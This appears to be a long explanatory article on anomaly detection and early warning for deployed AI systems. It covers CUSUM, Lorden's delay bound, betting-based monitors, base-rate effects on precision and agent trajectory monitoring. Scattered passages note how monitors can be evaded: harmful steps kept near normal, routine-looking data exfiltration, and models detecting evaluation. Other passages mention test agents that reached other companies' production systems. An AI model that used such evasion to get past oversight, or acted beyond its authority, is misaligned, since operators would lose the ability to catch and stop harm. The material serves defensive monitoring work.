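# Anomaly detection and early warning for AI systems under physical, infrastructure and cyber threats

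## What anomaly detection and early warning mean for an AI system

Anomaly detection means comparing a system's behaviour with a model of its normal behaviour and identifying the differences. Early warning is the further step of alerting people to a danger while they can still act on it. Both predate AI. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in manufacturing, which engineers used to inspect a process when a measurement fell outside set limits. In 1987, Dorothy Denning published a model of intrusion detection that compared activity on a computer with statistical profiles of each user's past behaviour.

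Here the monitored system is itself an AI system, such as the driving software of a car, a model that reads hospital scans, a chatbot on rented servers, or an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Developers test such systems before release. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may behave differently when given the same input twice. Operators therefore have to keep monitoring after release, and what matters then is how early they can notice trouble and how they respond.

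### Departures from normal

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the idea a precise form. Let $p^{+}(x)$ be the probability density of an observation $x$ when the system is behaving normally. The anomalies are then the observations that normal behaviour would rarely produce:

$$A = \{x : p^{+}(x) \le \tau\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. The trouble is that $p^{+}$ is almost never known. Operators estimate it from past data, and the estimate can go wrong in two ways that Ruff and colleagues stress: normal cases may differ so much among themselves that real anomalies disappear among them, and normal behaviour may itself change over time.

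Under this definition, an anomaly need not be harmful. *Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026), a tutorial on machines that combine software with physical parts, defines an anomaly more strictly, as a value that should not occur at all, and calls a rare but possible value only an "outlier". The looser definition fits practice better because a program can compute how far a reading lies from past readings, but a person usually has to find out afterwards whether the reading should have occurred.

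A monitor is a program that scores a running system and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that an operator runs one over 1,000 tasks carried out by an agent, and that a later investigation finds 20 of the tasks to have been harmful. The counts, invented for illustration, might look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
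| Normal tasks | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of harmful tasks that the monitor catches, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of normal tasks that raise an alarm, is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four alarms are false, despite the low false-alarm rate, because the base rate (the share of all tasks that are harmful) is just 2%.

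All three figures change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful tasks but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful task a higher score than a random normal one. If three harmful tasks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two normal tasks score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The harmful task has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The AUROC does not account for the base rate, so an operator cannot infer from a high value how many alarms will be correct.

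These numbers also don't measure when the alarms came. The monitor in the table would still have a recall of 80% if all 16 correct alarms had come an hour after the damage.

### Unusual, harmful, or still preventable

A monitor's score is evidence of whether an event is unusual. Whether the event is harmful and whether anyone can still prevent the harm are separate questions. People easily confuse the three because the answer to all of them is yes in the textbook case, such as a burglar caught at the window at 3 a.m.

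Unusual behaviour can be harmless. A health-care security leader quoted in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) gave the example of an authorised user who may open the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats a long absence as suspicious will flag the user's return, even though it is part of their job. An AI agent that prepares a company's annual accounts would trigger the same alert every year.

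The opposite case, a harmful action that looks routine, is worse. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, considers an agent that forwards a document. This is routine collaboration if the recipient is a colleague of the user, but it may be theft if the recipient is a stranger. The record of the step contains the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the address and the result, but telling the two cases apart also requires the user's contact list. A threshold on rarity would not help, because such an agent forwards documents routinely.

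Lead time is the time, or the number of steps, between an alarm and the harm it concerns. An alarm is an early warning only if the lead time is longer than the time it takes to deliver the alarm, decide what it means and act. In a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, reported by Help Net Security, just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair. The figure covers anomalies of every kind, including many that have nothing to do with AI, and a team can often block an account long before it closes the case. By comparison, *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), a Help Net Security account of a product launch, reports the vendor Sysdig's description of a ransomware campaign in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds.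 Both numbers come from companies that sell monitoring, and neither measures lead time directly. But if they are even roughly right, a procedure that waits for a person to finish investigating will be too late for some kinds of harm, and an automatic system will have to hold or block the action first.

### One odd input, a lasting shift, an odd sequence

Normal behaviour can break down in different shapes, and a monitor built for one can be blind to another.

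The simplest anomaly is a single out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in the model's training data, such as a picture of a knee given to a model for chest scans. Sometimes an anomaly depends on context. Ruff and colleagues observe that a mean daily temperature below freezing is normal in the Antarctic but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. Similarly, an altitude reading of 100 metres is normal for a drone in flight but anomalous for one on its landing pad.

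A distribution shift is a change in the data a deployed model receives, compared with the data its developers built or tested it on. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter, no single image looks wrong, but the model's accuracy may fall for months. The inputs may change, as with the scanner. The mix of cases may change, as when an epidemic makes one diagnosis far more common. Or the link between input and correct answer may change, as when fraudsters adopt new methods and some payments of a kind that used to be legitimate are now fraudulent. This last change is the hardest to detect because the inputs can look the same as before. Operators can find it only by comparing the model's outputs with the correct answers, which they often lack. Rao and colleagues cite research on deployed models which found that correct answers arrive late, cost too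 much or never arrive.

A shift also makes the monitor's model of normal behaviour out of date, so the monitor may start to raise alarms on everything. The operator can retrain it on recent data, but if an attacker caused the shift, the retrained monitor will treat the attack as normal.

Finally, a sequence can be odd although each of its members looks normal. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of fake accounts on a social network: each may pass for a real account, while the unusually dense web of links among them gives the group away. For agents, the sequence is the trajectory, the record of observations, reasoning and actions in one task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, sort faulty trajectories into three types:

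- The agent fails at the task, through bad reasoning or a wrong action.
- The agent succeeds but wastes steps, for instance by going from A to B and back to A.
- The agent carries on when the task is already finished or has become impossible.

Liu and colleagues argue that filters on single tool calls, or on the final answer, miss many of these faults because the evidence lies in the order of the steps. Their monitor reads the history so far at fixed intervals and returns a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. The agent can then go back to the state before the error and try again. They mostly study error and waste rather than attacks, but the order of steps also matters for detecting attacks. An agent that reads a customer file, compresses it and uploads it to a server may be stealing data, even though each step is an ordinary operation.

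### Three classes of threat, and what operators can watch

Physical threats include attacks on buildings and sensors that are faulty or fed false signals. A driverless car may brake for a nonexistent obstacle because someone has aimed a laser at its lidar, the instrument that measures distance with light pulses.

Infrastructure threats are failures of power, cloud services or hardware. For example, a processor in a data centre may start returning wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. A chatbot that depends on that processor may then give wrong answers.

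Cyber threats cover intrusion, manipulated inputs and agents that act outside their authority. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed examples of the third, in which agents or models in test environments reached other companies' live production systems.

These classes describe causes, and an operator sees symptoms first. A car that brakes for no reason may have a dirty lens, a failing chip or tampered software. To tell these apart, the operator needs measurements from more than one place:

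- sensor inputs, such as camera frames, lidar returns, and readings of speed and position;
- outputs, meaning the labels, text or commands that the model produces;
- activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input;
- actions, such as the files an agent opens, the tools it calls and the accounts it uses;
- hardware, including error counts, temperatures and the results of test calculations whose answers are known;
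- power and network supply, such as voltage, battery reserve and lost connections.

Few operators can watch all six. A company that rents a model over the internet typically sees its own inputs and the model's outputs, but only whoever runs the model has access to the activations. Rao and colleagues found the same division across the industry, with developers, hosts and providers each holding part of the information and the logs spread across many machines.

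Much of the commercial interest is now in monitoring the actions of AI systems. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Google product that monitors agents for policy violations, misuse of tools and other suspicious behaviour. What a monitor can detect still depends on which record of those actions it reads. Sysdig says that for each action an agent writes in its own log, the operating system's kernel registers about seven processes carrying it out. This is an early figure from Sysdig's own product, and one legitimate action may well require seven processes, but a monitor that reads only the agent's log cannot check whether those processes were needed.

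*Cyber–Physical Systems* warns that adding a monitor also adds risk, because the extra hardware and software can fail in new ways and give attackers new points of entry.

### The four parts of an early-warning system

Disaster planners have thought about warnings for longer than AI developers have, and they distinguish a warning system from a detector. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes a standard definition, which the General Assembly adopted in February 2017 as part of a common terminology. According to UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), an early warning system enables people, governments and businesses to take timely action before a hazardous event, and it may include four elements.

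The first is knowledge of the risk, which is based on systematic data and assessment. For an AI system, this means knowing which failures would matter, whom they would hurt and what the system depends on. A hospital lacks this knowledge if it does not know that the AI that reads its scans and the backup for that AI share one cloud provider, and monitoring cannot make up for this.

Detection and forecasting come second. This is where monitors belong, along with everything about thresholds and recall.

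The third element is communication. An official source has to send out a timely, accurate and usable warning that includes how likely the event is and what it would do. "Anomaly score 0.93" is not usable on its own, because the duty engineer needs to know which agent is involved, what it can access and how long there is to stop it. Warnings also need a clear route. At NIST's workshops, Rao and colleagues heard from practitioners who did not know where to report a model's odd behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

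The fourth part is preparedness to respond. Someone must have the authority to stop the system, and the operator should prepare a fallback mode, a reduced way of operating, in advance. A car might limit its speed, and a hospital might return to human readers. One workshop participant complained that the plan was unclear once a monitor had detected an anomaly. This is a single anonymous remark, but it describes an organisation where the fourth part has failed completely, even though the second may work perfectly.

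UNDRR warns that failure in one part of an early warning system, or poor coordination among the parts, could make the whole system fail. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* describes how four organisations each lead one of the four parts in the UN's campaign to extend warnings to everyone, with the World Meteorological Organization leading on detection. The United Nations' *Early Warnings for All* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in October 2025 that 24 hours' notice can reduce damage by up to 30 per cent. That figure is for natural hazards and is not an estimate for AI failures. The reduction also depends on people knowing what to do with the 24 hours, so a better detector by itself may reduce damage very little.

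### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Claims about monitors for AI rest on different kinds of evidence. A mathematical result holds wherever its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold in a particular data centre. Controlled experiments can measure recall and lead time because the researcher knows where the fault is. Liu and colleagues, for example, planted errors in good trajectories to build a set of 63,484 trajectories, half of them faulty. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in real use, where faults are likely to be much rarer, and Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Measurements on large fleets of machines give real failure rates, but only for the failures that the operators' tests expose. Surveys and operators' accounts are good evidence of what people do and how confident they feel, but weaker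 evidence of whether their monitors work, particularly when a vendor runs the survey. A case report can show that a chain of failures is possible but not how common it is, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news happens to cover. Standards and laws record what organisations should or must do, but other evidence is needed to show whether organisations comply and whether compliance prevents harm.

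## What the mathematics of detection guarantees and rules out

A monitor usually gets its evidence one piece at a time, such as a sensor reading, an answer or a tool call. After each piece, it must either raise an alarm or wait for more. Waiting makes the alarm more reliable but shortens the lead time. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection and worked out its core for factory production lines. The results apply equally to AI systems, as long as someone can describe what normal measurements look like.

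### Adding up weak evidence

Shewhart's control charts judge each measurement by itself. That works for a large, sudden fault, but a small fault that persists may never push a single measurement outside the limits. Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, credits the remedy to E. S. Page, who proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative:

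$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability density of a reading in normal operation and $p_1$ is its density after the change. The logarithm is positive when the reading $x_t$ is more likely after the change than in normal operation, and negative when it is less likely. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

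Suppose that a temperature sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the fault of interest raises the mean to 1. The logarithm then simplifies to $x_t - 0.5$. In these invented readings the fault begins at the fifth:

| Reading number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
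| $x_t$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| $x_t - 0.5$ | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

With a threshold of 4, which is low but keeps the table short, the alarm comes at the tenth reading, the sixth since the fault began. No reading exceeds 1.9, so a control chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations would have missed the fault. Without the reset, a month of normal readings would drive the total far below zero, and the readings from a real fault would first have to bring it back up.

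CUSUM can take inputs other than sensor readings. A method called CURA applies it to scores for the successive steps of an AI agent's work.

### How long the wait has to be

Could a cleverer procedure be faster? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, supplied the theory that answers this. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden's criterion fixes the mean time $G$ between false alarms, counted in observations, and then looks for the smallest worst-case delay. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains what "worst case" means here: the change comes at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful run of earlier observations. For large $G$, the smallest achievable delay is roughly

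$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{D}, \qquad D = \int p_1(x)\,\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data after the change and the data before it, which is the average amount each reading adds to the CUSUM total once the change has happened. The numerator, $\ln G$, is the threshold. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) states that a CUSUM with threshold $h$ runs for at least $e^h$ observations on average before a false alarm, so a threshold of $\ln G$ gives an average of at least $G$. After the change, the total climbs by an average of $D$ per reading and reaches that threshold in about $\ln G / D$ readings. Lorden proved that no procedure does better in the limit of large $G$, and *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal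 by his criterion for every $G$.

For a Gaussian with unit variance whose mean shifts by $\mu$, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$. A shift of 1 gives $D = 0.5$, so with $G = 10{,}000$ the formula gives $9.21/0.5$, or about 18 observations. A shift of 0.25 gives $D = 0.031$ and about 295 observations, sixteen times as many.

These figures are first approximations, and at this value of $G$ they are too high. A more refined textbook approximation, which allows for the resets and for the total overshooting the threshold, gives about 15 observations for the larger shift and about 150 for the fainter one. Faint changes still take far longer to detect than obvious ones, but the formula does not give an exact minimum.

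Making false alarms rarer adds little detection delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of $G$. Suppose an operator watches 1,000 agents and takes one observation of each per minute. With $G = 10{,}000$ for each agent, the fleet produces 144 false alarms a day, more than most teams would read. Raising $G$ a thousandfold cuts this to about one a week and delays detection by a further $\ln 1000 / D$ observations, which is 14 minutes for a shift of 1 and nearly four hours for a shift of 0.25.

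### How near a working detector comes

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies this theory to a language model that starts to make things up in the middle of an answer. The observations are tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. The data are 2,700 answers from the RAGTruth collection, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages; 943 of the answers contain at least one. The detector receives 33 measurements for each token, including the probabilities that the model assigned to its words.

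Itkin estimated $D$ at about 3.5 per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of $\ln 100 / 3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Mean delay on the onsets it caught |
|---|---|
| CUSUM with assumed Gaussian densities | 41 tokens |
| Linear score for each token | 31 tokens |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 18 tokens |
| Recurrent neural network that accumulates evidence | 11–13 tokens |

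These delays understate how slow the detectors are, because they leave out missed onsets, and every detector caught fewer than a third of the onsets. When Itkin included the missed ones, the delay was 56–66 tokens. Hallucinated passages in this collection last 11 tokens on average, so a typical one is over before even a successful alarm arrives. The detectors were also allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. Answers are around 120 tokens long, so that means roughly one false alarm in every faultless answer, which is too often for any product to interrupt its users.

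Itkin proves that a CUSUM accumulates evidence more slowly than $D$ unless its score is the true log ratio or a rescaled version of it. The best detector's score realised only 1/4.5 of the available evidence, and recalibrating the score could not recover the rest. If the estimate of $D$ is right, this loss explains most of the gap between the detectors' delays and the ideal delay. But Itkin obtained that estimate, 3.5, by treating the 33 measurements as independent Gaussians, and elsewhere calls the same model wrong for these data. If the measurements carry overlapping information, the estimate is too high, so the ideal delay is longer than 1.3 tokens and the detectors are closer to it. The low recall doesn't depend on that estimate.

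### Betting against "nothing has changed"

CUSUM requires the probability densities of the data before and after a change, and for most AI systems nobody can write down either. A newer family of methods requires less information and can be explained as a betting game. A bettor who doubts that a system is behaving normally starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of her wealth before each observation. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, meaning that her expected wealth after each bet equals her wealth before it. She cannot go into debt. If she still becomes rich, something has probably changed.

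Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this exact. If nothing has changed, the probability that her wealth ever reaches $1/a$ is at most $a$. To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has $1/a$. No stopping rule can raise the average outcome of a fair game above her initial wealth of 1. If a share $q$ of all possible runs reach $1/a$, those runs alone contribute $q/a$ to the average, so $q/a$ is at most 1 and $q$ is at most $a$.

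This guarantee is useful for monitoring because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An operator who runs a fresh significance test at the 5% level every day has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days, if the tests are independent. With a wager, she can check the result after each observation for as long as she likes, and the total risk of a false alarm stays below $a$.

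Suppose a company checks its chatbot's answers and tolerates an error rate of up to 10%. The bettor multiplies her wealth by 2.8 for each wrong answer and by 0.8 for each right one. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the game is fair, and at lower rates she loses on average. If the company raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. If the error rate rises to 30%, the logarithm of her wealth grows by about 0.153 per answer on average, and her wealth reaches 100 after about 30 answers. Lorden's formula gives nearly the same number of answers, because the divergence between error rates of 30% and 10% is 0.154.

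However, the stakes have to suit the size of the change. If the error rate rises only to 12%, the same bettor loses money in the long run, even though the system now makes more errors than the company allows. Smaller stakes would make the change detectable, but only after about 2,200 checked answers.

Her earlier losses also delay detection. Suppose the chatbot first gives 100 answers with 5 errors. Her wealth falls to about a ten-millionth, and a later jump to 30% errors takes about 135 answers to detect instead of 30. Restoring her wealth to 1 whenever it drops below 1 prevents this delay. On the logarithmic scale this is CUSUM's reset to zero, so Page's procedure is equivalent to betting with these free top-ups. Because she didn't win the added money by betting, Ville's guarantee no longer covers the whole future. Instead, the mean time between false alarms is at least $A$, where $A$ is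 the wealth that triggers the alarm, and the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $m/A$.

An operator should ask for both the mean time to false alarm and the probability of a false alarm in a fixed interval. Tartakovsky warns that a long mean time does not guarantee a low probability. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs an extreme example in which a monitor makes a random choice at the start. It nearly always raises an alarm at once, and in the remaining cases it uses a threshold so high that the mean time to false alarm is still as long as promised.

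### Choosing what the monitor treats as normal

The null hypothesis is the statement that the bettor bets against. The operator must choose it carefully, because the method limits false alarms only while that hypothesis is true. Recent work has moved away from the hypothesis that the data have not changed at all, which is too strict for any system in daily use. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows mild changes in the inputs. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) allows any change that leaves the error rate acceptable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does something similar when few correct answers are available. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues,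 2026) keeps the strict hypothesis but extends the betting method to free text and images.

| | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Cases keep the same distribution, apart from a mild shift in inputs that the method estimates | Correct outcomes are available; the estimate of the shift is right | Probability of ever raising one at most $1/c$, for an alarm at wealth $c$ |
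| Timans and colleagues | The expected loss, given the past, never exceeds a chosen limit | Loss lies between 0 and 1; a correct answer follows every decision | Probability of ever raising one at most $\delta$, for an alarm at wealth $1/\delta$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | The average loss since deployment never exceeds the initial loss by more than a tolerance | Loss lies between 0 and 1; every round has some correct answers | Probability of ever raising one at most a chosen $\delta$ |
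| Zhou and colleagues | All observations are independent and have one unchanged distribution | A separate sample of $m$ normal observations | Mean time to a false alarm at least $1/\alpha$, as $m$ grows without limit |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change but the predictions stay accurate, because the training data included many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. If the hospital sees far older patients than before, or if a new microbe infects children, the predictions fail.

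The WATCH method ranks each new case by strangeness, for instance by how far the prediction was from the outcome, and computes the share $p$ of reference cases that were stranger. If nothing has changed, every value of $p$ is equally likely. The bettor can bet on low values, which multiplies her wealth by $1.5 - p$, bet on high values, or abstain. A second wager uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, WATCH reweights the reference cases to match the new mix of patients, so that a mild shift causes no alarm. If the main wager raises an alarm anyway, the shift was too severe to adapt to. If it raises an alarm while the inputs look unchanged, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with the new microbe. The hospital can use this distinction to decide what to repair.

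The betting rule also sets a minimum delay. No single case can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5, so reaching an alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 12 cases, even if every case is a disaster. WATCH therefore suits gradual decay better than sudden catastrophe. Prinster and colleagues report that earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption the theory needs, which they have since added, and that the practical and experimental claims still stand.

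The method of Timans and colleagues has weaker requirements, since it works on a model that the operator rents and cannot inspect, and assumes nothing about the cause or speed of the shift. The chatbot wager above uses their formula, which multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda(z - \varepsilon)$ after each case, where $z$ is the loss, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated level and $\lambda$ sets the stake. The method runs a separate wager for each candidate setting of the system, such as the cut-off above which the system flags an input as an outlier, and rejects any setting whose wealth reaches the alarm level. The guarantee applies to each setting separately. With 100 acceptable settings and $\delta$ at 5%, the method may wrongly reject five on average, and the guarantee does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

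### When correct answers are scarce

A betting-based test of the error rate cannot update until the correct answer is known. Timans and colleagues assume that the answer becomes known after every decision, which is realistic for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand but not for a diagnosis that a pathologist confirms three months later.

Zhang and colleagues use a second model, which may be a language model acting as a judge, to assess outputs that people have not checked. Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of 10,000 such outputs. People also check 200 other outputs and find errors in 10% of them, where the judge found errors in only 7%. The judge is evidently missing about three percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the system is 11%. The method raises an alarm when a cautious lower bound on the system's current average loss exceeds a cautious upper bound on its initial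 loss by more than the tolerance. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise and delays the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

The 200 outputs must be a random sample of what the system currently produces. If people check only the outputs that users complain about, the correction is wrong and the guarantee fails.

An average since deployment is also slow to reflect a sudden failure. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 rounds with an error rate of 5%, the tolerance is another five percentage points, and the error rate then jumps to 25%. The average passes 10% only after 334 more rounds. Until then the null hypothesis is still true, and an alarm would count as false even if the failure was obvious to everyone using the system. Operators who worry about sudden failures would need to restart the average from time to time, and the restarts would need their own allowance for false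 alarms.

How much delay does a shortage of labels cause, at best? Cao derives a lower bound. Let $b$ be the share of cases for which the operator can afford a correct answer in normal times, and let $A$ set the strictness about false alarms. If the monitor decides when to buy a label only from the labels it has already bought, its worst-case delay is roughly at least

$$\frac{\ln A}{D} + \frac{1}{b}$$

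The first term is Lorden's, with $D$ now the divergence between the new error rate and the tolerated one. The second is the time spent waiting for the next label. A monitor that obtains one label every 100 rounds gets no new evidence for 99 rounds if the change comes just after a label. For a rise from 10% to 30% errors with $A = 10{,}000$, gathering enough evidence takes about 60 rounds and waiting for a label adds about 100, so a better statistical test would address the smaller part of the delay.

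Cao shows that inputs cannot replace labels, even though they are free to observe. In a study of income prediction with US survey data, moving the model from California to Washington, DC, or to South Dakota changed the average inputs by comparable amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that raised an alarm on the inputs alone would have treated an improvement and a serious failure alike. Cao proposes that the monitor request labels when the inputs shift and raise an alarm only on the basis of those labels. In Cao's Gaussian model, this removes the waiting term when a harmful change also shifts the inputs. When a change does not shift the inputs, no strategy can avoid the wait. A drawback is that a harmless shift in the inputs makes the monitor request nearly every label. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Cao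 used large language models in developing the proofs, so the exact constants warrant more caution than the distinction between evidence and waiting.

### Streams of text

Free text makes it hard even to choose what to measure. An AI scribe, which drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation, might begin to write longer notes, drop medication doses or adopt a different tone. Zhou and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a narrow measure detects the change it was built for but misses others, while a broad one responds only weakly to any change. A person reading the notes would suspect a problem after a few and then look for more examples of it, but in a classical test, choosing the measure after seeing the data invalidates the limit on false alarms.

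In a monitor based on betting, the bettor can choose any measure before each new note, based on past notes. The bettor's return is the value of that measure on the new note minus its average over a fixed set of notes from the normal period. If nothing has changed, the expected return is about zero whichever measure the bettor chose. Zhou and colleagues tested one bettor that learns from numerical representations of the text and another that uses a language model to propose concepts in plain words. On three real datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed measure at the same level of false alarms. When the change was narrow and easy to put into words, the monitor that used proposed concepts was the fastest, and it also gave staff a readable account of what had changed.

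The average over a finite set of notes is never exactly right, and Zhou and colleagues prove their limit on false alarms only as the set grows without bound. A set of 30 was enough in their experiments, but an average of 30 values is typically off by 18% of a standard deviation, and a CUSUM that runs long enough will register an offset of that size as a small, lasting change. For a newly installed scribe with a month of notes, only experiments support the claim that false alarms stay rare. The method also detects change whether or not it is harmful, so a hospital that adopts a new note template should expect an alarm.

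### What a false-alarm limit does not promise

A limit on false alarms does not guarantee detection, since a monitor that is switched off satisfies every such limit. Guaranteeing detection requires assumptions about the harm, such as how far it moves the measurements, in which direction, and whether it lasts. The bound on detection time in Timans et al. holds only under additional conditions of this sort. An attacker has good reason to violate them, for instance by keeping each step so close to normal that $D$ is nearly zero. A running total is of little use when a system's worst failure is a single irreversible action, because the harm occurs with the first observation.

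The limit also assumes that the distribution of normal readings doesn't change. Suppose the threshold of a CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 is set so that false alarms come once in 10,000 observations on average. If the room then warms slightly, harmlessly raising the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, the finer approximation used earlier gives a false alarm about once in 520 observations, nearly twenty times as often.

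The newer methods reduce this problem by widening the null hypothesis, but the wider it is, the more changes they miss. A monitor that tolerates any error rate below 10% won't raise an alarm when the rate climbs from 2% to 9%, even if the seven-point increase comes entirely from one group of patients.

### Rare harm and the flood of false alarms

All these limits concern alarms in normal operation, whereas the person who answers an alarm cares about precision. Stefan Axelsson made the difference central to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$, Bayes' theorem gives

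$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A very good detector might have a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It could run on a million agent sessions of which 10 are harmful, or on a million sessions from a benchmark in which 8.1% are harmful.

| | 10 harmful in a million | 8.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 10 | 81,000 |
| Correct alarms | 9.9 | 80,190 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 919 |
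| Precision | 1% | 99% |

Both columns describe the same detector. Almost every alarm is real on the benchmark, but in the rare-harm case a reviewer reads about a hundred false alarms for each real one. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to real use better than the share of alarms that are real, but only if the harmful and normal sessions resemble those in the test.

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of harm by $r/f$, which is 990. If the odds are 1 to 99,999 before the alarm, they are still only about 1 to 100 after it. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Raising the recall from 99% to 100% would only increase the multiplier from 990 to 1,000.

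A second, equally good check on each flagged session is usually easier to arrange. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it multiplies the odds by 990 again and raises the precision to about 91%, while the combined recall falls only to 98%. Independence is difficult to achieve, because two language models that read the same log are likely to wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent session. A check that uses another source, such as the operating system's own records, is more likely to make different mistakes.

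### Anomalies that nobody has described

Everything so far assumes some idea of how a bad case would change the measurements. For out-of-distribution inputs, developers often hope for a detector that learns from normal examples alone and recognises anything else. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, comes as close as desired to the best detector in its class as the data grow, at a guaranteed rate in every situation under consideration.

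If the situations include every possible combination of normal and abnormal data, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors accept and reject the same inputs. Overlap between normal and abnormal inputs is enough to cause this. For example, two hospitals might train their models on identical scans. At the first, a certain kind of blurred scan nearly always shows an ordinary chest, while at the second it mostly shows a body part that the model has never seen. The model should accept the blurred scan at the first hospital and reject it at the second. An algorithm that sees only the training scans must make the same decision at both, so it is wrong at one of them, and more training scans of the same kind won't help.

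Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable even when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, if two conditions hold. First, the class of detectors must have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how large a set of points its detectors can divide in every possible way. Second, there must be no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a detector in the class can accept as normal. Ordinary classifiers on continuous measurements commonly meet both conditions.

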